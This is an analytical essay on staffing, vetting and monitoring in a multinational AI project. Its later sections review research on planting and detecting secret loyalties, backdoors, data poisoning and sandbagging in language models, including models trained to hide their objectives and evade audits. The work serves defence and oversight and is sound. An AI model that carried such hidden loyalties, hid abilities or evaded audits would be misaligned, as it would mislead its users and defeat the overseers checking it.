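A strict rule would also exclude many of the people who know how to build the models. The usual estimate is that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which used career information from September 2022. CSET merged three lists of the top 100 researchers, ranked by papers, citations and a measure combining the two. The merged list had 217 people, of whom at least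 152 were born or educated abroad. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

CSET's 70% figure counts researchers who had taken any degree abroad, not necessarily foreign citizens, and CSET had no reliable information on citizenship. Many of those from abroad had presumably become Americans, since most of the researchers were late in their careers or retired and most of those from abroad had probably arrived before 2010. About three-quarters of the 217 were mainly at universities while they published the papers in question, so they are also a poor guide to the staff of an AI company today.

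Other estimates classify authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country where they took their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 27% of authors at American institutions had Chinese first degrees in 2019. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* gives 38% for 2022, slightly more than the 37% with American first degrees. *China is winning the AI talent race* gives roughly 35% for 2025.

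The worldwide share is higher and easy to confuse with these figures. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 47% of top researchers in 2022 had started in China. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites "nearly 50%" when warning that a secret American project might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it wanted to hire, but that percentage includes researchers in Beijing who would not apply to such a project.

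Accounts of where these graduates go conflict as well. Just Security reports that 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang give 56% for 2019, and Sheehan helped compile the original data. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% were still in China in 2025, so the share in the United States has probably fallen since 2019.

The country where a researcher took their first degree doesn't always match their citizenship. Some people with Chinese degrees are now Americans, and some people who grew up in China took their first degree in the United States, as Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out. A ban on Chinese citizens would therefore probably exclude less than 35% of an American-hosted project's potential researchers, but still many of them. A rule admitting only the host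 country's citizens would also exclude the British, Indian and Taiwanese researchers who had kept their citizenship.

Most Chinese researchers who reached the United States have stayed so far. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later. Ten had moved to China, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. If a nationality rule drove more people home, it would protect the files they never saw, but they would strengthen a rival laboratory with everything they had legally learned.

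### Judging people individually

The alternative is to vet each person. This is slower, but American arms-export rules already provide a model. The rules count every citizenship a person has held, but under section 126.18, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access, according to Just Security. For certain transfers, an employer can rely on a clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

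Screening individuals for foreign ties examines those ties directly, whereas citizenship is only a rough sign of them. It could flag an American with a company in Shenzhen and pass a Chinese-born engineer who left as a child. Nowrasteh's data give this approach some support, because native-born Americans of Chinese descent were no more common among native-born spies than in the population. Ancestry alone therefore doesn't seem to predict spying, though recent ties might.

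The test could still become a nationality rule again. An applicant who phones his mother in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with a Chinese national. If an officer counted every such call against an applicant, almost nobody who grew up in China would pass. Under a sensible version of the test, the officer would consider who the relatives are, whether the Chinese government has leverage over them, and what the job would let the applicant take.

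Companies that handle controlled technology usually put such checks into a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for who may use the technology and under what conditions. The plan covers physical and computer security, screening, training and regular reviews of whether the procedures work.

In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that AI laboratories adopt such plans, with stricter checks for more sensitive access. For most employees, the laboratory would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. It would review the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. These people would fill in detailed questionnaires about topics like foreign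 influence and financial trouble, and the checks would continue throughout their employment.

The strictest checks would affect few people. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories doesn't require permission to read those of a full frontier model. Some protections can also apply to everyone, making theft harder regardless of the thief's nationality. After Edward Snowden, an American contractor, leaked secrets from the National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks.

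Vetting has an uneven record, however. Of the 67 recent spies in Herbig's study, 37 had passed vetting for a clearance at Secret level or above before they began spying. About half of the 67 were 40 or older when they began, which suggests that a check on hiring often comes too early. One of them, Benjamin Bishop, was a 59-year-old defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he emailed her classified information.

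All 67 were American citizens and would have passed a nationality rule, so the evidence doesn't show that such a rule would do better. The count also leaves out everyone whom vetting turned away or deterred. The evidence suggests that vetting needs to be continuous and that a project can't rely on it alone.

Employment law can make it harder to keep vetting confidential. In California, where most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone may have to tell that person what it is looking into and offer them a copy of the report. But a counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that candidates shouldn't receive such assessments. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the laboratory only a recommendation.

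### The case for stricter rules

Some American politicians think individual checks are too weak. Nowrasteh describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn to deny Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and technology. In 2025 Cotton also proposed barring Chinese nationals from the US national laboratories unless officials granted a waiver. Under the arms-export rules, the government's policy is already to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that a laboratory may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests, but oppose excluding them from models in general.

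The best reason for a stricter rule is that vetting depends on records. If an applicant spent her first 25 years in China, American investigators can't rely on the Chinese police for her file. They can't easily interview her teachers or find out whether an official has visited her parents. Even if she is loyal, her citizenship matters because it affects how much investigators can check.

A single theft of the weights could also do enormous and permanent damage. Nowrasteh cites research showing that East Germany benefited from industrial espionage in the West mainly through a few very good pieces of information. A project may reasonably turn away many honest applicants to avoid one such theft.

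Nowrasteh concludes that the threat doesn't justify a ban on Chinese immigration. But restricting a few dozen posts would do far less harm than an immigration ban, so someone could accept his conclusion and still want only member nationals to handle the weights. Excluding citizens of hostile states from those posts seems defensible when nobody can check their backgrounds. Extending the restriction to all staff would do much more harm and add little protection, since most of them couldn't copy the weights. The same reasoning gives little support for excluding citizens of allied countries, whose governments can help with the investigation.

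Proposals for tighter security don't have to concern nationality. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If it did, the government could use its own investigators to vet people individually.

### When the employee's own government holds the records

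Dutch officials can check the Dutch engineer's debts, travel and police record far more easily than Americans can. They also have good reason to look for ties to Russia, because a Russian agent would be betraying the Netherlands too. But if she is secretly copying files for Dutch intelligence, the Americans would be relying on the Dutch government to reveal its own spying.

American investigators couldn't solve this by applying their usual standards more strictly. Those standards treat foreign influence as a warning sign, and an engineer on the Dutch government's payroll is under foreign influence by design. If that disqualified her, it would disqualify everyone the partners sent, including the people they were relying on to monitor the host. The project would have to distinguish ties to outside powers, which vetting can help to find, from ties to a member government, which are already known.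 Because the engineer's ties are of the second kind, limiting what she can copy makes more sense than asking whether she is loyal to the Dutch government.

The host could also abuse vetting. If it can reject a partner's engineer for secret reasons, it can reject the one most likely to find something embarrassing. The partner would see only a recommendation, so it couldn't tell whether the host rejected her over a Russian bank account or because she is good at reading training logs.

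But the host also takes a risk if it leaves the decision to the partner. British security officials had reports that Fuchs was a communist and cleared him anyway. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance and let him into the Manhattan Project without fully investigating him themselves.

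## How mixed staffing is meant to catch cheating, and what compartments do to it

Investigators vet a Dutch engineer because of what she might take out of the project. Her own government sends her partly to watch for cheating, and vetting has little to do with how well she can do that. She can notice cheating only if she has access to the right files or rooms, and which ones she needs depends heavily on the kind of cheating.

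### What a foreign colleague could notice

| Violation by the host | What a witness would need to see |
|---|---|
| Copying the weights for its own government | Access logs for the storage servers, records of large transfers, the door log of the machine room |
| Training a model without telling the members | The schedule of jobs on the chips, the electricity use, the machine hall |
| Planting a secret loyalty in the joint model | The training data and code actually used, with a history of changes to both |
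| Skipping safety tests | Raw test results, with dates and the exact version of the model |
| Preparing to seize the project | Lists of who holds passwords and keys, guard rosters, orders from the host's ministries |

Staff can detect the copying of weights without having access to the weights. A Dutch administrator who helps keep the storage logs might spot a huge transfer at three in the morning, while a Dutch researcher who used the model all day would notice nothing. Receiving a copy of the logs every month wouldn't be enough, because the host's administrators could alter them.

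*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the staff who would know about undeclared training. If the host used the project's own data centre, they would include the researchers doing the work, the officials who ordered it, the people who manage the machines, and colleagues whose legitimate work was altered as cover. If it used a secret data centre, builders, chip suppliers, maintenance crews and procurement staff would know too. Few of those people would work for the joint project, so its foreign staff might see only indirect signs, such as a good engineer disappearing for four months.

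A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone trains into a model so that it serves one party while appearing normal. To catch the host planting one, the Dutch engineer would need the final dataset and the code that selected from it, since a clean sample proves very little. (The next section covers experiments on how much access an inspector needs to find such a loyalty afterwards.)

Skipped tests are easier to catch. She would need the raw results, because a summary is easy to fake, and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one the project is about to release.

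Most preparations for a seizure would happen in the host's ministries, where no foreign engineers work. Inside the project, a foreign engineer might notice that the host had replaced foreign administrators with its own, or had grouped the foreign accounts so that one command could close them all. Either change could have an innocent explanation, so her report would be a warning rather than proof.

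Mixed staffing also helps people notice things by accident. Someone who shares an office with the data team can see it working late on a job nobody has mentioned. Compartments prevent both these chance observations and the planned checks, and later granting a formal right to inspect the dataset wouldn't restore the chance observations.

### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The idea that people who do dangerous work are the best placed to police it goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an early American plan for controlling atomic energy. Five consultants, including Oppenheimer, wrote it in early 1946. (Conant and Groves, who had kept the British away from plutonium production, sat on the committee that recommended it to the Secretary of State.)

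In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a system of inspection in which nations would run their own reactors and inspectors would catch any nation that diverted material to bombs. The consultants unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail.

One reason was that inspectors would not know enough. They could hardly find a hidden plant if they didn't know its method was possible, and people who only inspect soon fall behind a changing technology. The consultants thought the controllers had to be as well informed as the operators.

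They also doubted that good scientists would take the job. One estimate was that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would spend their days checking accounts and looking for bad faith. The consultants called this "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The inspectors would be foreigners questioning people of every rank, and governments would sometimes threaten, bribe or coerce them, or be accused of it.

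Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium mines, refineries and plants that made bomb material, and would license nations to run safer reactors. Its engineers would visit those reactors to give technical advice and would see more than an auditor could.

A monopoly would also make violations easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants point out that discovering an operation that shouldn't exist is much easier than telling whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully.

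No government tested the plan, because the authority was never created. The argument about knowledge applies well to AI, where methods change quickly and someone who had never trained a large model would struggle to recognise a suspicious training run. The argument about monopoly applies less well to a project's own data centre. The project is supposed to train models there, so someone could unlawfully plant a loyalty in a model during otherwise lawful training.

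Under mutual monitoring, governments in a joint AI project would rely on their nationals to watch the project and its host. The consultants instead planned for the authority to watch the nations, and they left oversight of the authority mainly to a United Nations body. They did expect a staff of many nationalities to give governments some direct contact with the authority.

They also did not expect the staff to prevent a seizure. They thought a host country could always overpower the authority's guards, so they wanted to spread the plants among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have their own. MacAskill's plan to put half of the data centres outside the United States would offer similar protection, even if no one foresaw the seizure.

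### An illustrative calculation

These figures are invented. Suppose forty people can open the training data, 25 from the host and 15 from other members. Each of the 15 has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting a given violation, independently of the others. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.9^15, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one does is about 79%. If only two people from other members have access, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. If none have access, it is zero, though someone from the host might still report the violation.

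Now suppose everyone has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one of the 25 host nationals leaks is 1 − 0.998^25, or about 4.9%. Admitting the 15 foreigners raises the chance of a leak to 7.7%. If each foreigner instead has a 2% chance of leaking, it rises to about 30%.

| Foreigners admitted | Chance of detecting a violation | Yearly leak risk if foreigners leak at 0.2% | Yearly leak risk if foreigners leak at 2% |
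|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 52% | 6.2% | 17% |
| 15 | 79% | 7.7% | 30% |

The answer depends heavily on how often the foreign staff leak, which nobody knows. The espionage figures in the previous section give little reason to think allied staff leak ten times as often as the host's own, but they don't give a rate for people with this sort of access.

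Whether to admit the foreigners also depends on how likely the host is to cheat. If that chance is 10% a year, the 15 foreigners add about 8 percentage points to the yearly chance that a violation happens and is caught. At the lower leak rate they add about 3 points of leak risk, so admitting them makes sense if catching a violation is worth at least a third as much as preventing a leak. At the higher rate they add 25 points, and catching a violation would have to be worth about three times as much as preventing a leak. This calculation understates the value of witnesses, because a host that expects to be caught may not cheat.

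The 10% chance of noticing also depends on where the foreigners work. Three foreigners on the data team itself, each with a 40% chance of noticing a violation, would together detect 78% of violations. Even at the higher leak rate, the total leak risk would be about 10% rather than 30%. A project that wants witnesses should therefore place a few on the teams where they are most likely to notice violations before it spreads many across the project. Mixed compartments (small closed groups that must include nationals of several members) follow the same reasoning.

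The weakest assumption is that the 15 chances are independent, because the host chooses where to cheat. If it puts the added documents in a compartment that no foreigner can open, all 15 chances fall to zero together, and hiring another 15 foreigners wouldn't help.

Orders have a similar effect. If each of the 25 host nationals had even a 1% chance of reporting a violation, together they would catch 22% of violations, slightly more than the two foreigners do. But the host government could order all 25 to stay silent and threaten them with prison under its secrecy laws. If they all obeyed, adding more of them would make no difference.

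The foreigners could be silenced too, if their own government made a deal with the host. If all 15 come from one country and there is a 50% chance of such a deal, the chance of detection falls from 79% to 40%. If three come from each of five countries, and each government has an independent 50% chance of making a deal, the chance of detection is about 52%. Spreading the posts across countries helps because no single government can order all the foreigners to stay silent. It would help less if all five governments depended on the host for their defence, since the same threat might work on all of them.

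### Why a good witness is also a risk

The Dutch engineer is a useful witness because she can report to the Dutch government, which the host doesn't control. That government can protect her, and her career at home doesn't depend on the host's approval. But the host also has to expect that she would give the Dutch government anything else it asked for. If the project cut her ties to the Netherlands, the host could trust her more, but the Dutch government would lose its witness.

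*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a similar problem between rival states. A state that agrees to limit its weapons has to let the other side see enough to be confident that it isn't cheating. But inspectors who see that much may also learn where the state's bases are weak.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other monitors it. If the state can only cheat in secret, it will keep to a deal when

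δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitors catch the arming in a given period, and λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period. G is what success is worth compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the two sides gain from the deal compared with punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, since the deal ends if monitors catch the arming or the new weapon appears. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain.

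In an invented example where λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and the discount is ignored, monitors need at least a 22% chance of catching the cheater if G is 40, and at least a 67% chance if G is 80. A host that expected a decisive advantage from a private AI model would similarly need much closer watching than one that expected a small commercial lead.

Monitoring can also reveal too much, so that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if monitoring can deter cheating without revealing that much. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

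Their historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. They reached no such deal on armies and air forces. France insisted on inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

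Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s largely to protect Saddam Hussein's life. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it for weapons would have exposed how he was protected. They conclude that without this problem the 2003 war would have been avoided. That is hard to know, since Washington had also been trying to overthrow him, but Iraqi recordings do show officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime.

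In a joint AI project, the host is the state that might cheat and the partners are the monitors. A partner's engineers who read the training code to check for tampering would also learn how to build the model, and their government could leave and start its own project. This trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is milder than it is between enemies, because the members have already agreed to share a lot. But in Coe and Vaynman's theory, it gets worse when the evidence of cheating is close to other secrets, and in a joint project the same file may be both the evidence and the secret.

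How much compartments weaken detection depends on the violation. Electricity records and job schedules can help expose an undeclared training run but reveal little about how to train a model, so a host has only a weak justification for keeping them from foreign staff. It has a stronger justification for restricting training data and code, which reveal more about how to train a model, but its partners need these to find a hidden loyalty planted in the model. If the host withholds both kinds of information, it is probably more concerned with hiding its activities from its partners than with preventing leaks.

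A Cold War example is more hopeful. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on certain missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union settled for narrower inspections, which protected other military secrets and which both thought would catch enough cheating.

### Whether the witnesses would speak

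A foreign engineer who notices signs of cheating still has to report them. Recent papers on verifying AI agreements differ on how far governments could rely on such reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and could check a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues like that these methods are simple and need no new technology, but consider their reliability unclear. Both papers mainly discuss states checking one another's separate projects, though most of the reasoning also applies to partners in one project.

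A large secret may be hard to keep because someone might talk, but a violation may need far fewer people than a whole AI project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, while preparing a few thousand documents might take only a handful of people, whom the host could choose for their loyalty. AI systems also do a growing share of the programming and research, so fewer people need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but a host could remove that behaviour if it had enough people willing to keep quiet about it.

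Secrecy oaths are a more basic obstacle. Staff would probably have to swear not to disclose the project's secrets, and export law could treat a technical report to a foreign government as an export. So the Dutch engineer could break the law just by telling her government what she had found. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. She could describe the violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. That would considerably reduce the risk of leaks. For the agreement to protect her, the founding treaty would have to override the host's secrecy laws, and the host would have to accept this before anyone had accused it of a violation.

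She might also be afraid. If she lives in the host state, it can cancel her visa, search her flat or watch whom she meets. Baker and colleagues suggest sending all relevant staff on regular visits to a building that the monitors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host couldn't tell who had reported something.

During these visits, staff could compare the host's official claims with what they knew from their own work. This matters because compartments may leave each person knowing only a fragment of what happened. The Dutch engineer may know nothing about a secret training run, but she may remember that her job stopped for a week, although the official record shows the chips working on it without a break. An investigator who collected several such discrepancies could find a violation that no single witness had recognised. This method would fail if the host kept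 everyone with a relevant fragment loyal, and Baker and colleagues concede that enough compartments and loyalty might allow all the accomplices to lie.

Some witnesses may stop looking for cheating. After five years in Virginia, an engineer may trust her American colleagues more than the officials who sent her, and may want to stay. Her government could replace her every two or three years, but then more people would see the files, and each new engineer would need time to learn what normal work looked like.

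Governments could use professional auditors instead. Under Article IX of a draft treaty to restrict research towards superintelligence, an international agency could interview researchers, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and keep auditors inside high-risk organisations. Auditors have a clear advantage under need-to-know rules, because checking is their assigned task. But they would have trouble keeping up with the people who do the work. The commentary on the draft cites an estimate by David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Few of them would want to spend their careers auditing other people's work.

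### When the monitors spy

The host's fear that monitors will collect more than evidence of cheating has a precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. National governments supplied and paid most of its staff.

In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on the Iraqi army. According to Springer's summary of the story in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians installed a system in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders said they had known nothing about the spying.

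The newspaper relied on unnamed officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman, David Leavy, would not comment on whether information had been kept from UNSCOM, but said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM's work. The government had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept Iraqi security services' radio messages, which makes the story more believable. Scott Ritter, a former inspector who didn't prove all his claims, went further and claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it.

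According to Amorim (1999), *Report of the First Panel*, UNSCOM still accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995. Coe and Vaynman attribute that discovery to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law after a family quarrel. If they are right, an insider revealed what four years of inspections had missed, which supports having witnesses inside a project, although this insider was a member of Saddam's family rather than a foreign government's employee.

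The spying made further inspections harder to defend. Amorim's panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, and the United Nations (2000) plan for the new body made most of its staff UN employees. Like CERN's staff, they could not take instructions from any government, and governments could not try to influence them. Inspectors also had to follow need-to-know rules for information such as the timing of visits.

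These rules made the staff less useful to their home governments. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that "as far as we are aware" seven British nationals worked full-time for UNMOVIC, and that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government when it hired them (Hansard, 2002). Britain could tolerate this because UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council, where Britain had a permanent seat.

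A joint AI project could adopt a similar arrangement. The Dutch engineer would report what she saw to an inspectorate rather than to her own government, and the inspectorate would answer to all the members. The host would have less reason to fear that she was collecting its methods for the Netherlands, and the Dutch government would still learn about a violation if the inspectorate did its job. The Dutch government would need some assurance of that, because the host could make the arrangement useless by choosing the head of the inspectorate or deciding which files its staff could open.

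## What an inspector must see to find a hidden loyalty in a model

An inspectorate that could open any file would still have to know which files to ask for. It could check the transfer logs for signs that someone had stolen a copy of the weights, but it has no similar record to check for a model's secret loyalty to the host. Nobody can find such a loyalty just by reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. Researchers have therefore planted hidden aims in models and tested what other people needed to see to find them.

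### Why a partner would worry

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three ways of subverting a model. An attacker can give it a general political slant, plant a backdoor (a trigger that switches on bad behaviour), or train it to pursue one party's goals across many situations without a trigger. They worry least about the slant because ordinary tests find it fairly easily. For example, a tester can ask the same question about Dutch and American trade policy and compare the answers.

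They mainly have in mind foreign spies attacking American models, but the harms they describe would worry a partner too, such as briefings that favour someone else's interests or coding agents that leave security holes in important software. A foreign spy would first have to get poisoned data past the developer's filters, while the host's own staff already run the training. MacAskill's draft treaty would forbid training the model to be loyal to any single country, but the ban would only help if someone could detect a breach.

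Ordinary use is a poor way to detect a hidden loyalty. A Dutch ministry might give the joint model thousands of tasks a week, such as translations and budget tables, in which Dutch and American interests don't conflict. When those interests do conflict, advice that favours Washington may look like a reasonable judgement. Suppose an honest model would take the American side in half of close calls and a disloyal one in 60%. The ministry would need about 150 comparable cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and it might not face that many in a decade.

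Testers can invent 150 cases in an afternoon, so they should do better than users if they know which cases to invent. Their other options depend on their access. With black-box access, they can only send the model queries and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights and internal workings. Neither term covers the training data, which has mattered at least as much in the experiments so far.

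### Four teams and one model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes a game in which four teams examined the same model. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers during training. The model in the game had a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. For instance, it believed they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes that didn't need any. It had 52 such beliefs, all based on fictional research, and generally didn't admit to the objective when asked.

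| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used only queries and data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Not found after more than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the same evidence, a few hundred documents about the fictional research among 4.5 million texts. Team 1 needed only one researcher, who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active, and one of them led to the documents.

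This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a text search that matches by meaning, and one of the documents came up twentieth. The search used only the training data and a small, unrelated model. The autoencoder did find the relevant feature in some cases where text search failed, for example when the researchers started from a recipe with unwanted chocolate. They concluded that tools like the autoencoder can help in principle, but that the game didn't settle whether they help in practice.

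The game also didn't vary access to the weights and the data separately, since each team had either both or neither. Team 3 comes closest to a test because it succeeded without using the weights it had. This suggests that the data made the difference. However, Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, and four teams with different skills can't establish much.

Team 4's failure was partly bad luck. Team 3's queries had produced mentions of a fictional Oxford study, which the model would describe in detail to anyone who asked about it by name, but Team 4 never came across it. Team 4 also couldn't rule out the more ordinary explanation that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly. Looking at the training data would have ruled that out.

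A partner shouldn't expect its own search to go this well. The documents in the game stated the secret in plain words, and the organisers gave the teams the actual training data, including these documents. A cheating host would try to avoid stating the secret plainly or handing over the real data.

### A model loyal to a politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger studied a case closer to what a partner would fear: they made versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so even the largest was small for 2026. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently.

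It did this in about 70% of the test conversations designed to set it off. When the conversation was about a different politician, it did so at most once in 100. In everyday chats the models wrote almost exactly as the originals did, so an ordinary user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed query methods 30 times each on every model. One method asked about the loyalty directly, and another had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. The methods found nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or knew which circumstances set the loyalty off but not whom it served. When the questions named the politician, the highest success rate in any test was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

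That figure means five revealing answers in 30 attempts, and an auditor who got five such answers would have caught the model. This is fairly good news for a partner, because it starts with an obvious suspect. But Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data in which harmless conversations diluted the poisoned ones. Using the politician's name, the same methods got one revealing answer in 150 attempts from each of two of these models, and none from the third.

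The host could also make the model loyal to a less obvious beneficiary, such as one ministry or one company. An auditor could work through a list of possible beneficiaries and situations, but testing 50 of each, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search far too expensive. A government might pay for it, but it would still fail if the right pair wasn't on the list.

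Reading the training data worked better. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, truly poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Seven conversations picked at random from the first set would have included about one that was poisoned, so the monitor was clearly useful there. The counts are tiny, though, and one different rating in the last row could have changed the result from one in three to none. The monitor also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about 12, and it gave only five the top rating.

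Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is true for a small dataset, but the false alarms become a problem in a large one. In Marks's game only one text in 10,000 was suspicious, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 1% chance of including any. An inspector would have to scan everything. Lamerton and Roger's monitor raised two false alarms in each sample of 100, and at that rate 4.5 million texts would produce about 90,000. If it caught 40% of the suspicious texts, it would find about 180. (The two experiments used different kinds of text, so this is only a rough guide.)

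An inspector would therefore want the whole dataset and enough time to search it in several ways.

A complicated loyalty may leave an inspector more to find than a simple backdoor would. Lamerton and Roger could plant a simple backdoor with fewer than 1,000 examples, but used about 60,000 conversations to train in a complicated loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If the difference holds for much larger models, a host that wanted a complicated loyalty would have to hide more training data.

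But this assumes that poisoned texts look suspicious to a reader. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might craft data that a monitor can't recognise. They cite *Phantom Transfer*, a February 2026 paper by Draganov and colleagues whose subtitle calls data-level defences "insufficient" against poisoning. Related research has found that one model can pass traits to another through text that seems unrelated to them. If a host used such methods, the Dutch engineer could read every document in the dataset and find nothing wrong, so she would have to examine the model itself.

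### When opening the model didn't help

Lamerton and Roger ran no white-box tests. They cite earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected a different kind of planted behaviour, and suggest trying the same approach on their models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared white-box and black-box tools in February. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

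The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one that used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

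Some of this was due to the agent, which sometimes ignored a good clue from a white-box tool or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better. The percentages cover all 14 behaviours, some as obvious as flattery, so they don't measure the chance of finding a loyalty to a country. Because the agent never saw the training data, AuditBench can't show whether the data would have helped more than either kind of tool.

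The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from examples of it, while the easiest had learned from documents describing it. Marks's model had learned partly from such documents, which is another reason to think his teams had an easy case.

False alarms were a bigger problem in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors had 160 person-hours to query the models and measure their internal activity. They correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three innocent models.

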